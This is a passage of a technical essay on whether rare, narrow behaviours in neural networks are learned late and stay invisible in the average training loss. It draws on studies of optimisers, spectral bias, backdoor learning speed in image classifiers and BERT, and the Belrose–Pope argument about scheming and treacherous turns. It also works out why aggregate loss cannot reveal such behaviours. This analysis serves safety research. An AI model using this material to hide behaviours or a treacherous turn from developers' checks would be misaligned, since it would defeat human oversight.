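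Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* that Adam still learns common items better than rare ones. Muon is a newer optimiser that adjusts a whole matrix of weights at once, with steps of equal size in all of the gradient's independent directions. When models had to recall facts that occurred at very different rates, both optimisers did well on common facts, but Muon did better on rare ones. Wang and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified one-layer memory, Muon learns common and rare items evenly, whereas Adam can learn them very unevenly, depending on how the network encodes them.

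They also trained a language model with 160 million weights. After 10,000 steps, its validation loss was 3.57 with Muon and 3.92 with Adam. When they used Muon only for the parts of the model thought to store facts, the loss was 3.59, so most of the gain remained. This fits their explanation, but a lower average loss doesn't show by itself that the improvement came from rare items.

The optimiser therefore changes how strongly rarity delays learning. Basri and colleagues derived their density formula for ordinary gradient descent, so it may overstate the delay in language models, which developers usually train with Adam or similar methods. This is an inference from the experiments with rare classes, because nobody in these studies tested the formula under Adam.

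### Why small networks may never learn a rare task

Even with Adam, a small network may fail to learn a rare task however long it trains. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied this by training networks on 32 tasks at once. Each task required a set of output numbers that depended on input features no other task used. The network first compressed an input of 1,024 numbers into $N$ numbers, then calculated every task's answer from them. If $N$, the network's width, is smaller than the total number of features, the tasks compete for those $N$ numbers.

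Let $\pi_k$ be the occurrence rate of task $k$, and let $\lambda_{k,j}$ be the amount by which the loss on that task falls when the network captures its feature $j$. This $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue that describes the task, not the network's kernel. Huang and colleagues define the utility of the feature as

$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j} ,$$

which is how much capturing it lowers the average loss over all tasks. They prove that the best network of width $N$ keeps the $N$ features with the highest utilities. Strictly, this describes the best final network, but they expect features to be learned in the same order during training.

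Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the examples and a rare one 5%, and each task has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on.

| Width | Feature added | Utility | Average loss | Rare task's own loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | – | 1.645 | 1.645 |
| 1 | Common task, first | 0.950 | 0.695 | 1.645 |
| 2 | Common task, second | 0.238 | 0.457 | 1.645 |
| 3 | Common task, third | 0.106 | 0.352 | 1.645 |
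| 4 | Common task, fourth | 0.059 | 0.293 | 1.645 |
| 5 | Rare task, first | 0.050 | 0.243 | 0.645 |

A network of width 4 learns nothing about the rare task. Adding one unit of width reduces that task's loss by 61% but lowers the average loss by only 3% of its starting value.

In this set-up, each extra thing a wider network learns lowers the average loss no more than any of the things the narrower network learned. If real language models follow the same rule, the extra abilities of a larger model are the ones that individually lower its average loss least. This is an inference from the ordering, and Huang and colleagues do not report it. Many such abilities together can still lower the loss considerably.

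The trained networks' losses closely matched the predictions. Wider networks improved mainly on the rarer tasks, including, in one setting, one that made up only 0.25% of the examples. Huang and colleagues extended the runs for six widths from the usual 100,000 steps to a million. The error on tasks that had not fitted into a network stayed near that of a model that always predicts the average, which suggests that scarcity can do more than delay learning.

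When the tasks differed in complexity (the number of features they needed) as well as in occurrence rate, the network could learn a strong feature of a rare task before a weaker feature of a more common one, so occurrence rate alone did not determine the order. Utility still predicted the losses in this case.

### Learning and forgetting between encounters

Small networks did learn from examples of a rare task, but they lost what they had learned before the next example appeared. Huang and colleagues explain this as interference from common tasks, which change the shared weights as long as the network has more to learn about them. A narrow network never finishes learning the common tasks, so their updates keep overwriting the rare task's features. A wide network eventually fits the common tasks well enough that their updates become weak.

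A rare feature can stay in the network only if it has higher utility than the weakest common feature it would replace. In the example above, a network of width 4 has to give up some of a common feature with utility 0.059 to start learning the rare task's first feature. The rare feature's utility is only 0.050, so training reverses the exchange.

The speed of forgetting is easiest to see with a single shared unit and two tasks. Huang and colleagues measure how far the unit has turned away from the common task and towards the rare one. With step size $\eta$, each step on the common task shrinks a small turn by a factor of about $1-2\eta$. After $G$ such steps, the fraction left is roughly

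$$e^{-2\eta G} .$$

If $\eta$ is 0.01, about 14% remains after 100 steps and less than 0.01% after 500. In a simulation with a second unit, each unit specialised in a different task and the network kept both.

If this explanation is right, the gap between encounters should matter even when the overall occurrence rate stays the same. To test this, the researchers withheld the rare task for a fixed number of steps, up to 1,280, and then put enough examples into one batch to make up the difference. Narrow networks learned something from each of these batches but lost almost all of it before the next. Wide networks kept part of what they had learned and built on it. Longer gaps reduced the final result at every width, but much more steeply in the narrow networks.

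### Injected tasks in language models

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo language models, whose code and training data are public, in five sizes from 4 million to 4 billion weights. The models trained on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, into which the team inserted examples of new tasks at rates from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. Each batch had about four million tokens, so one example per batch is an occurrence rate of $2.4\times10^{-7}$.

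The team chose 100 tokens at random and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, a third token followed two of these and showed whether the first number was smaller than the second. In modular addition, the third token was the one whose number equalled the sum of the first two, after subtracting 100 if necessary. Each task had 10,000 possible pairs, and the team kept half of them out of training to test whether a model had learned the rule or only memorised examples.

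Larger models learned the rarer tasks much better, on both the unseen pairs and the training examples. For modular addition, only the larger models showed grokking, and only at higher occurrence rates. In grokking, a model first memorises its examples and much later starts to answer new ones correctly. When the team inserted the comparison task at different rates, the models learned the versions in order from most to least common.

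Gaps between examples had an effect here too. The team kept the overall rate the same, inserting either one example in every batch or larger groups at longer intervals, up to 100 examples every 100 batches. Short gaps made almost no difference, but longer ones left the models with a higher loss on the task.

To look for interference, the team compared the weight changes from training on ordinary text with those that would improve the comparison task. They measured the similarity in the units most involved in the task, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In the model with 20 million weights, the similarity averaged 0.10 and swung widely from batch to batch, so ordinary text kept disturbing those units. In the model with 1 billion weights, it averaged less than 0.0001, with a spread of 0.02.

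These experiments also compared models' loss on the rare task with their aggregate loss on general text. At occurrence rates from $2.4\times10^{-6}$ to $2.4\times10^{-5}$, models of all sizes with the same aggregate loss had about the same loss on the comparison task. At $2.4\times10^{-7}$, larger models had a lower task loss than smaller ones with the same aggregate loss, and the smaller models stopped improving on the task one after another. Aggregate loss alone was therefore not enough to tell how well a model had learned the task at that rate.

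The evidence covers two artificial tasks, and Huang and colleagues did not test larger models or models trained for much longer relative to their size. They also chose rates of occurrence similar to those of comparable tasks in ordinary text, so behaviours that are much rarer could follow a different pattern. They present interference as one of several explanations for why larger models learn more, alongside differences in what a network can represent and how efficiently it uses data.

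The warning about the obscure town matters for one training token in a million, or about four tokens in each of these batches. This rate is between the one at which model size made a difference at a given general loss and the one at which it did not. But associating one name with a warning may be much easier than learning the hidden order of 100 tokens, and an easier behaviour can have a higher utility at the same occurrence rate. If all the passages about the town came from one website and appeared close together in training, a small model could learn the warning and then lose it.

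## Whether narrow behaviours are high-frequency functions and so learned late

Scarce data is one reason to expect a model to learn the warning about the obscure town late, and the shape of the behaviour may be another. If a model warns about one town but describes all the similar towns neutrally, its output changes sharply at one point in input space and stays level around it. A sharp change over a short distance requires high frequencies. If narrow behaviours are therefore high-frequency functions, networks should learn them late even when data are plentiful.

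### The frequencies in a narrow bump

The simplest model of a narrow behaviour is a bump on a flat line. A Gaussian bump (a bell curve) with height 1 and width $\sigma$ has the formula $f(x)=e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}$. Fourier analysis gives the amount of each frequency $\kappa$ that it contains:

$$\hat f(\kappa) = \sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\; e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2\kappa^2} .$$

This is another bell curve, with a width of $1/(2\pi\sigma)$, so a narrower bump contains a wider range of frequencies. On an interval of length 1, a bump of width 0.01 contains frequencies up to about 16 cycles, plus smaller amounts of higher ones. Its squared-error energy is $\sigma\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 0.018, which it adds to the squared loss of a network that has learned nothing about it, if the data are spread evenly. A wave of height 1 across the whole interval has an energy of 0.5, about 28 times as much.

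Halving the bump's width while keeping its height the same doubles its range of frequencies and halves its energy. For data on a circle, learning time grows with the square of the frequency, so the highest frequencies in the narrower bump take four times as long to learn as the highest in the wider one. Narrower bumps therefore take longer to learn fully and contribute less to the average loss, but neither effect causes the other.

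However, a bump's strongest components are its low frequencies. The table shows how much of the bump a network has learned once it has fitted all the waves up to a given frequency and none above it. This is a simplification, because real networks learn neighbouring frequencies at overlapping times. The calculation joins the interval's ends to make a circle, and the last column uses the square law.

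| Highest frequency learned | Height at the centre | Squared error removed | Relative learning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cycles | 0.17 | 24% | 1 |
| 10 cycles | 0.49 | 65% | 11 |
| 30 cycles | 0.94 | 99% | 100 |

The network learns the waves up to 10 cycles in roughly a ninth of the time it needs to reach 30 cycles, and by then it has removed about two-thirds of the squared error. Its output has a bump in the right place, but the bump is too wide and only half as high as it should be. If language models learn in the same way, a model would first develop a weak tendency to warn about several similar towns and only later restrict the warning to one. A tester who asked about the similar towns might then notice this tendency before the behaviour was complete. This prediction comes from the calculation, and none of the experiments described here tests it.

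### Smooth functions with sharp spikes

The calculation shows which frequencies a spike needs, but not whether a network with spikes can still perform well on average. Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) studied this question in *Mind the spikes* through benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts new data well. They showed that this can happen if the fitted function is "spiky-smooth", meaning that it follows the true pattern almost everywhere but has a sharp spike at each training point, just tall enough to reach the noisy value there.

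To produce such functions, they add a second, very narrow kernel to an ordinary smooth one:

$$K(x,x') = K_{\text{smooth}}(x,x') + \rho\, K_{\text{spike}}(x,x') .$$

$\rho$ is small, and the spike kernel is close to zero unless the two inputs nearly coincide. A training step on one point therefore has a slightly larger effect on that point and almost no additional effect on any other. This adds about $\rho$ to the eigenvalue of every pattern of error on the training points, so even the slowest patterns shrink at a guaranteed minimum rate. The network can fit them with spikes that leave the rest of the function almost unchanged.

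Haas and colleagues also built a neural network with this property. It had two layers and 20,000 hidden units, and its activation function was the usual ReLU plus a tiny sine wave, with a height of about 0.014 and about 16 cycles per unit of input. They trained it on 15 points from a circle, with noise added to the correct answers. The network quickly fitted all 15 noisy values, and its error on 10,000 test points was close to the lowest possible. By separating the two parts of the activation, they found that the oscillations from the many units reinforced each other at the training points and cancelled out between them, which produced the spikes.

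This shows that a low average test error does not rule out large errors at particular inputs. The test points almost never land on a spike, so the average barely changes. But the network needed a specially designed activation. An ordinary ReLU network trained on the same 15 points also fitted the noise, but its curve between the points was too smooth, so each wrong value pulled the output away from the truth over a wider stretch, and its test error was much higher.

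Haas and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In a space with a fixed number of dimensions, a model that fits the noise with slopes not much steeper than necessary keeps some avoidable error, however much data it receives. Roughly, with $n$ training points, each noisy value distorts the output over about $1/n$ of the space, so noise at most of the points adds up to a substantial error. By the same reasoning, a single exceptional value would distort the output over only about $1/n$ of the space. Ordinary networks can therefore have exceptions that are hard to see in an average when $n$ is large, but in a low-dimensional space these exceptions should also affect the outputs for nearby inputs.

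This may not hold for images or text, which have far more dimensions. Haas and colleagues cite earlier work showing that even standard methods can produce a function with a smooth part that predicts well and a spiky part that fits the noise when the number of dimensions grows with the amount of data. None of these studies measured whether a trained language model contains such spikes.

### When one cue makes a narrow behaviour simple

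A narrow behaviour looks like a spike only if the inputs that trigger it are close to inputs that don't. How close they are depends on how the network represents its inputs, as it did with the flower-shaped data that Rahaman and colleagues used. A learned feature can similarly make a narrow behaviour simple.

Suppose each input has 20 features that are either on or off, which gives 1,048,576 possible inputs. Any function of these inputs is a sum of terms, each of which depends on whether an even or odd number of features in some group are on. Changing one feature at random is more likely to change a term with a large group than a term with a small one, so group size plays the role of frequency.

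A response that appears whenever feature 1 is on can be written as a constant plus one single-feature term, which has the lowest frequency above zero. If the response appears only for one exact combination of all 20 features, it requires every possible term, all with equal magnitude. The average term involves ten features, and the constant and the 20 single-feature terms together contribute only 0.002% of the function's energy. This response is a spike, and it should be hard to learn for a network with the usual bias toward low frequencies.

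Now suppose feature 1 is on in only one input in a million. A response to it is then about as rare as a response to the exact combination, but it is just as simple as before because it still depends on a single feature. The network may still learn the response late because it is rare, but the function's frequency gives no additional reason to expect a delay.

The warning about the town could be either kind of function. If the town's name is a single token, the model has a distinctive cue from its first layer onwards. If the name consists of several tokens that also occur in other words, the model first has to recognise the combination, which is closer to the second case. Once a feature responds to the whole name, perhaps because recalling the town's population or region also requires it, the warning is simple to add.

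### How quickly networks learn planted patterns

Researchers have measured how quickly networks learn backdoors, which are behaviours that depend on a single cue planted in the training data. In these experiments, some training examples contain the cue, and all of them are labelled with the same class. The trained network classifies ordinary inputs normally but gives the planted answer whenever the cue is present, so an average score on ordinary inputs does not show the backdoor. Because a backdoor is a narrow behaviour, networks should learn it late if the argument is right.

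Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, found that networks learned planted behaviours early rather than late. They tested nine types of planted pattern in CIFAR-10, each in 10% of the training images, and plotted the average training loss separately for planted and ordinary images. For all nine types, the loss on planted images fell much faster during the first few passes through the data. For six types it was almost zero after two passes. For two of the other three, whose cues involve the network's internal features instead of particular pixels, the loss fell somewhat more slowly, but still faster than on ordinary images.

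Their explanation is that learning a planted pattern is easier than ordinary classification. The network needs to find only one reliable connection between a cue and a class, whereas ordinary photographs include many difficult cases. In support of this, loss fell fastest for the patterns that networks eventually followed most reliably.

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with a different network, three types of pattern, and several occurrence rates and cue strengths. In most cases, the loss on planted images again fell faster than the loss on ordinary ones, and it fell faster still when the cue was stronger or more common. But when the cue was a small mark on the image, as in one of the three types, the network learned the planted images more slowly than the ordinary ones, although it eventually learned the pattern well.

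Wu, Chen and colleagues suggest that the random alterations that developers commonly make to images during training interfered with the small mark. Li and colleagues trained without such alterations, and their networks learned the same type of pattern faster than ordinary images. This fits the idea that a cue must be consistent for a network to learn it quickly, but the two studies differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove the explanation.

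Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, write that networks generally learn planted examples more easily than ordinary ones. When they trained on CIFAR-10 with a pattern in 10% of the images, most images with a low loss were planted, but some ordinary images had similar losses, so no single threshold could separate the groups completely. Li and colleagues also note that some planted examples keep a high loss even while the average loss of planted examples falls quickly.

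### The occurrence rates in these experiments

The planted patterns were narrow but not rare. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so a pattern in 10% of the training images is as common as an entire class. The warning about the town matters for one token in a million, a rate 100,000 times lower. *BackdoorBench* includes patterns at rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%, and even the lowest of these is 1,000 times the rate for the town.

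Within this range, a lower rate already reduces how much faster planted patterns are learned. *BackdoorBench* used Li and colleagues' method to select the 500 training images with the lowest loss early in training. All 500 contained the planted pattern when it was in 10% of the training images, but none did when it was in 5%. Halving the rate removed any sign of faster learning from the selected images, although this result is for a single pattern type and may depend on where the selection stopped.

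Counting the examples a network encounters gives a more favourable estimate for very rare behaviours. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the network encountered 10,000 planted images in two passes through the data. A language model that encounters the town's warning once in every million tokens would need 10 billion tokens to encounter it 10,000 times. That is only 1% of a trillion-token training run, so if only the number of encounters mattered, the model would learn the warning very early.

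But when a behaviour is rare, each example has less effect, although Adam partly compensates for this. A small model may also have forgotten what it learned by the time it sees the next example. We therefore can't use the planted-pattern experiments to predict when a model would learn a one-in-a-million behaviour. They show that a narrow behaviour isn't necessarily slow to learn when examples are plentiful.

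### Measuring the frequency of a planted pattern

Fast learning alone doesn't show that a planted pattern is a low-frequency function. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*, measured the pattern's frequency directly. They trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with a planted pattern in some of the training sentences. During training, they split the model's output into a part that varies slowly and a part that varies rapidly as the list of numbers representing each sentence changes, so the frequency is that of the function, not of the text.

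On the planted sentences, almost all of the output belonged to the low-frequency part throughout training. The high-frequency part's share of the output was typically about 100 times smaller than on ordinary sentences, where it grew gradually during training. The error on the planted pattern fluctuated at first and then fell quickly, while the error on ordinary sentences fell more slowly. In both cases, the model fitted the low-frequency part before the high-frequency part. According to Wu, Zhang and colleagues, the model learned the planted pattern faster because its frequency was lower.

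This would directly contradict the claim that narrow behaviours are high-frequency, but the team analysed planted and ordinary sentences separately, so the measurement leaves out the most important change, which is the one between the two groups. All the planted sentences have the same correct answer, so a model that has learned the pattern gives nearly the same output for each of them. An almost constant output has a low frequency whatever happens elsewhere. *ProtegoFed* (2026), which restates the finding, describes the planted pattern as "many-to-one" and ordinary classification as "many-to-many".

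Whether a spike is high-frequency depends on how sharply the output changes when the cue is added to a sentence. A function can be flat on both sides of a boundary and still change abruptly across it. To test the claim about narrow behaviours, the team would have to measure frequency along paths between ordinary and planted sentences, much as Fridovich-Keil and colleagues did between photographs. The experiment shows only that the response is simple once the cue is present and that the model learns it quickly.

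Other kinds of simplicity can also determine the order of learning. In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt report that simple image classifiers first use information about how pairs of pixels vary together, and only later use the information that encodes edges and more complex patterns. They apply Fourier analysis to the images, not to the network's function. A network might learn a planted cue early if the cue changes these pairwise statistics, even if the function that detects the cue is not low-frequency.

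### Belrose and Pope's argument about a sudden turn

The claim that narrow behaviours are high-frequency also appears in an argument that a dangerous behaviour is unlikely. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, consider whether an AI system might scheme, that is, hide harmful aims during training to pursue them later. The moment such a system stops cooperating is called a treacherous turn.

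Most of their essay addresses a different argument, that training will probably produce a schemer because more possible schemers than honest systems would do well in training. The point about frequency is one of a few further objections. They write that networks are biased toward functions "whose outputs change little as their inputs change", whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it was no longer being tested. They conclude that spontaneous scheming deserves very little credence, perhaps 0.1% or less, though this estimate does not rest on the frequency argument alone.

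AISafety.info's summary of the argument instead describes the turn as a shift in behaviour between the training data and the data the system meets afterwards. But a slowly varying function can still reach very different values far from the training data. If an AI system meets very different situations after training, its behaviour could therefore become harmful without any high-frequency change. Belrose and Pope's original version avoids this problem because it depends on the signs being subtle, so that the inputs before and after the turn are close together.

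A sudden change also does not have to be mainly high-frequency. Suppose a function on a circle equals 0 on one half and 1 on the other. The lowest-frequency wave, with one cycle around the circle, accounts for 81% of the variation, and adding the wave with three cycles brings this to 90%. The higher frequencies only sharpen the jumps between the halves. A network that had learned just the first two waves would behave very differently on the two halves. A sudden change is mainly high-frequency only if the harmful behaviour occupies a small region, or switches on and off many times.

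The size of the region again depends on the network's representation. Inputs that seem only subtly different to a person may be far apart in the features a model has learned. If a model had one feature that distinguished tests from real use, a turn based on it could be as simple as the response to feature 1 in the earlier example. If the model had to infer the difference from many weak signs in unusual combinations, the turn would be much more complex. The argument doesn't establish which case applies.

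The AISafety.info commenter who found the argument too vague gave a similar reason, saying that it is unclear how to build a high-level concept such as deception out of low-frequency components and judge whether the result is low-frequency. The commenter added that rival claims about which goals are simple are just as vague. This is a serious gap because, without a way to assign a frequency to a treacherous turn, nobody can compare it with the frequencies that networks learn easily.

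The argument also seems to rule out things that networks do learn. Changing one digit in a sum changes the answer, and adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, yet language models learn to handle both. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the larger models learned modular addition, where replacing one token changes the correct output. A planted pattern is an even closer comparison, because a small cue completely changes the network's response, and networks usually learn this quickly. A preference for low frequencies therefore doesn't prevent networks from learning to respond very differently to similar inputs.

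A defender of the argument could answer that in all these cases the change lowers the training loss, because planted examples carry the planted label and sums come with correct answers. A treacherous turn is supposed to appear without any training example that calls for it. This distinction is fair, and it supports a weaker version of the argument. If two functions fit the training data equally well and one has an extra abrupt exception, the kernel theory suggests that a wide network will learn the smoother one.

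Most replies to Belrose and Pope discuss how to count possible goals, but one is relevant to this weaker version. A commenter accepts that deception is more complicated than honesty, because it requires long-term planning, and that this counts against a network having the ability at all. But people who worry about very capable AI systems already assume that training has produced the ability to plan and deceive, so its initial unlikelihood no longer matters. For the frequency argument, this means that a turn could be what a general planning ability produces in a new situation, rather than a separate exception added to an otherwise smooth function. A chess program similarly makes a very different move when one piece has shifted.

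Another commenter cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an AI system learned to play a video game. The coin it was supposed to collect was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of the training episodes was enough to correct this. Both rules worked equally well on the original training levels, and neither has an obvious frequency, so networks' preference for slowly varying functions would have been little help in predicting which one the system learned.

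### Reassurance and worry from the same premise

Belrose and Pope conclude that networks are unlikely to learn a behaviour if it is high-frequency. In the five-step argument, the same premise leads to the conclusion that networks learn the behaviour late and unseen. The two conclusions are compatible because they apply to different situations.

When some training examples call for a behaviour, gradient descent keeps reducing the error on them, though this can be slow if the behaviour is a high-frequency function. The worrying conclusion applies to such behaviours only if they are learned late as well as being narrow. The planted patterns show that a behaviour isn't learned late just because it is narrow.

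When no training example calls for the behaviour, a network that has it and one that doesn't can have exactly the same training loss at every step, so the loss can't show which one training has produced. Only the network's inductive bias, which favours some functions over others that fit the training data equally well, can then make the behaviour less likely. Belrose and Pope's argument has some merit in this case, but it still needs evidence that the behaviour is high-frequency in the features the model uses.

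The warning about the town belongs to the first situation, and the town's name is a consistent cue for it. If the model has a feature for the name, spectral frequency gives little reason to expect late learning, and any delay would come mainly from the low occurrence rate of one token in a million. If the model has to assemble the name from common tokens, the behaviour is closer to a spike, and both its spectral frequency and its rarity could delay learning.

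## How far a rare behaviour moves the average training loss

Scarce data and high frequencies can both delay learning, but the delay only affects when the loss falls. The size of the fall depends on how many tokens the behaviour affects and how much it changes the loss on each. For a behaviour as rare as the warning about the obscure town, the fall is far too small to see in an average.

### The dilution formula

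Suppose a fraction $p$ of all tokens call for a behaviour. We can split the average loss into two parts:

$$L = p\,L_{\text{in}} + (1-p)\,L_{\text{out}} ,$$

where $L_{\text{in}}$ is the average loss on the tokens that call for the behaviour and $L_{\text{out}}$ is the average loss on all the others. If the model learns the behaviour and nothing else changes, only the first part moves. When $L_{\text{in}}$ falls by $\delta$, the average therefore falls by

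$$\Delta L = p\,\delta .$$

Researchers usually measure a language model's loss in nats. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so lowering the loss by 5 nats multiplies that probability by about 148, for example from 0.5% to 74%. If learning to produce a rare warning lowers the loss by 5 nats on one token in a million, the average loss falls by 0.000005 nats.

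The occurrence rate usually matters more than the size of the improvement, $\delta$, because it varies over a much wider range. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 possible tokens has a loss of about 10.8 nats, so $\delta$ can exceed that only if the model started out confidently wrong. The occurrence rate can be a thousandth, a billionth or zero.

The formula doesn't depend on when the model learns the behaviour. A rare behaviour has a small effect because it seldom occurs, not because the model learns it late. A behaviour that improves the loss by 0.5 nats on 5% of tokens lowers the average by 0.025 nats, even if the model learns it on the last day of training. This is 5,000 times the effect of the warning.

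The change in the loss is also a poor guide to how many people will encounter the behaviour. One user query in 100,000 is about the town, so a service that answers a billion queries a day would receive about 10,000 such queries.

### How much text it would take to see the change

Developers estimate the average loss from a limited sample of text, so the estimate has some random error. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the tokens are independent, the standard error of an average over $n$ tokens is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. A common rule of thumb is that an effect should be at least two standard errors in size before we take it seriously. If we know exactly what the average would be without the behaviour, we need

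$$n = \left(\frac{2\sigma}{p\,\delta}\right)^2$$

tokens. With a standard deviation of 2 nats, this comes to 640 billion tokens for the warning. If we also had to estimate the baseline from a separate sample, each sample would need 1.28 trillion.

The effect is much easier to detect when the loss is averaged over only the tokens that call for the warning. The average loss over 100 of these tokens has a standard error of 0.2 nats, and the effect is 5 nats, or 25 standard errors. Finding 100 of them in random text would require reading about 100 million tokens, but a tester who knows the town's name can search for passages that mention it or write new ones.

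The difference grows as behaviours become rarer. If a behaviour occurred a tenth as often, a test using the aggregate loss would need 100 times as much text, or 64 trillion tokens, while collecting the same slice from random text would take only ten times as much, or a billion tokens. However, a tester has to know which slice to measure and can't learn that from the average loss.

The losses on real tokens in the same passage are correlated, because a passage that is hard to predict at the start is often hard throughout. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of a model with 50 million weights on 204,800 passages of held-out text, about 838 million tokens. The standard error was 0.00063 nats, about nine times the 0.00007 that independent tokens with a standard deviation of 2 nats would have given. At the measured level of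 noise, detecting the warning would take about 53 trillion tokens instead of 640 billion. The standard error was smaller for larger models, so detection would take less text with them.

The training loss that developers watch at each step is even noisier, because each value comes from a single batch. The standard error that Ajroldi and colleagues measured implies that a passage's average loss has a standard deviation of about 0.29 nats. In a batch of 1,024 such passages, the choice of passages alone would make the loss fluctuate by about 0.009 nats, 1,800 times the effect of the warning.

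### Scoring the same text before and after

Developers can remove much of the sampling noise by scoring the same held-out text at two points in training and subtracting one loss from the other. A difficult passage is difficult for both versions of the model, so most of its effect cancels out. The remaining sampling noise comes only from variation between passages in how much the loss changed.

In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) provide data for estimating how far a rare behaviour moves the average training loss. They calculated the probabilities that successive checkpoints of Pythia, a family of openly released language models, assigned to 10,000 texts. They then used the variation between texts in how these probabilities changed to estimate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure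 of how far two models' predictions differ. Late in training, checkpoints 1,000 steps apart typically differed by 0.01 to 0.05 bits per byte of text.

If we reverse their calculation and assume four bytes per token, the change in a text's loss had a standard deviation of roughly 0.015 to 0.034 nats per token. With that much variation, detecting a change of 0.000005 nats by comparing the same text before and after would take between 9 and 44 billion tokens. This is less than a thousandth of the 53 trillion needed without pairing, although the two estimates come from different models.

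However, this comparison measures the combined effect of everything the model learned between the two checkpoints. If the rest of its learning lowered the average loss by 0.001 nats in those 1,000 steps, that would be 200 times the effect of the warning. Scoring more text would give a more precise estimate of the total change, but would not show how much of it came from the warning.

Choosing checkpoints that are closer together also doesn't help much. Kishino and colleagues found that, late in training, the KL divergence between two checkpoints grew only slowly with the number of steps between them. According to the rates they report, the divergence between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart was about 50% to 70% of that between checkpoints 10,000 steps apart. They had no checkpoints at shorter intervals in this part of training.

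It would be cleaner to train two models that differ only in whether their training text includes the passages about the town. Both runs could use the same random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) shows the advantage of pairing runs by seed. The average test score of its ordinary models varied by 0.5 points across three seeds, but the gain from an extra stage of training, measured within each seed, varied by only 0.2 points.

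Pairing might help less with a change as small as the warning. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) cites earlier findings that a small amount of instability is enough to cause most of the variation in a model's final loss. If so, a few extra passages could alter the second run's training so much that the two final losses differ almost as much as they would with different seeds.

### Measured variation between training runs

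To find out how much the loss varies by chance, researchers repeat a training run with different seeds. Ajroldi and colleagues trained their 50-million-weight model five times and found a standard deviation of 0.00267 nats in the validation loss, after subtracting the noise caused by the limited amount of validation text. The variation was up to three times as large with higher learning rates or smaller batches.

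*Pre-training under infinite compute* reports a standard deviation of 0.0082 nats for a larger model with much less training text. Changing only the starting weights gave 0.0076, and changing only the order of the data gave 0.0072, so either change alone produced almost as much variation as both together. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) repeated its experiments on three separately sampled pools of text and found standard deviations between 0.0002 and 0.0032 nats, depending on the training settings. *SPICE* (2026) cites an earlier study that found a standard deviation of at most 0.011.

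| Source | Weights in the model | Runs per setting | Standard deviation of the loss (nats) | Multiple of the warning's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ajroldi and colleagues | 50 million | 5 | 0.0027 | 530 |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 300 million | 5 | 0.0082 | 1,600 |
| *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* | 1.5 billion | 3 | 0.0002–0.0032 | 42–640 |
| Earlier study cited in *SPICE* | 134 million | 4 | up to 0.011 | up to 2,200 |

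Even the lowest of these figures is about 40 times the effect of the warning. Given the variation Ajroldi and colleagues measured, a behaviour that changes the loss by 5 nats on each token it affects would have to affect about one token in 660 for the difference between two single runs to reach two standard errors. To detect the warning by averaging over repeated runs, a developer would have to train about 2.3 million models with the passages and as many without them.

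These standard deviations are rough, since each comes from only three to five runs of small models, and they don't transfer directly to other models. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) trained small models with seven seeds each and found that the variation between seeds changed systematically with the loss. Repeating large runs is expensive, so *SPICE*, like several studies it cites, uses one seed per setting. It also rounds losses to two decimal places, which would hide any effect as small as the warning's.

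A single run can still give some idea of how much results vary between runs. For *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with a billion weights each, varying the starting weights in half of them and the order of the data in the other half. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more between the last checkpoints of a run also varied more between runs. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, accuracy varied by 1.7 percentage points over the last 30 checkpoints. The study measured benchmark scores, so it doesn't establish that the training loss follows the same pattern.

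The average loss is still useful for detecting faults that affect a whole model. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended the Pythia family to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Two of the 50 runs had sudden spikes in their loss, and the same two had unusual test accuracy. Such spikes are visible in the average because they affect the model's predictions on many tokens at once.

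### Rare behaviours that lower the loss

The warning about the town lowers the training loss because the passages about the town contain similar warnings. Gradient descent therefore favours it, although the drop in average loss is too small for any developer to see. This can happen because the gradient contains a separate value for each weight, so the few tokens about the town can push particular weights in a consistent direction even when their effect on the total loss is negligible.

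Huang and colleagues inserted artificial tasks into the training text of language models, and their experiments show that a very small reduction in average loss can be enough for a model to learn a task. In their comparison task, the model had to predict which of two answers followed a pair of tokens. Once the model knows that only two answers are possible, learning the correct rule can lower its loss by at most about 0.69 nats per example. At one example per batch, the dilution formula gives a maximum fall in the average loss of about 0.00000017 nats, a thirtieth of the warning's effect. The larger models still learned the task better at this rate than the smaller ones did.

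Huang and colleagues could see this because they knew which task they had inserted and measured its loss separately. Anyone with only the aggregate loss would have had no reason to look for the task. But a signal this weak is not always enough for a model to learn the task, because a small model can forget it between examples.

### Rare behaviours that raise the loss

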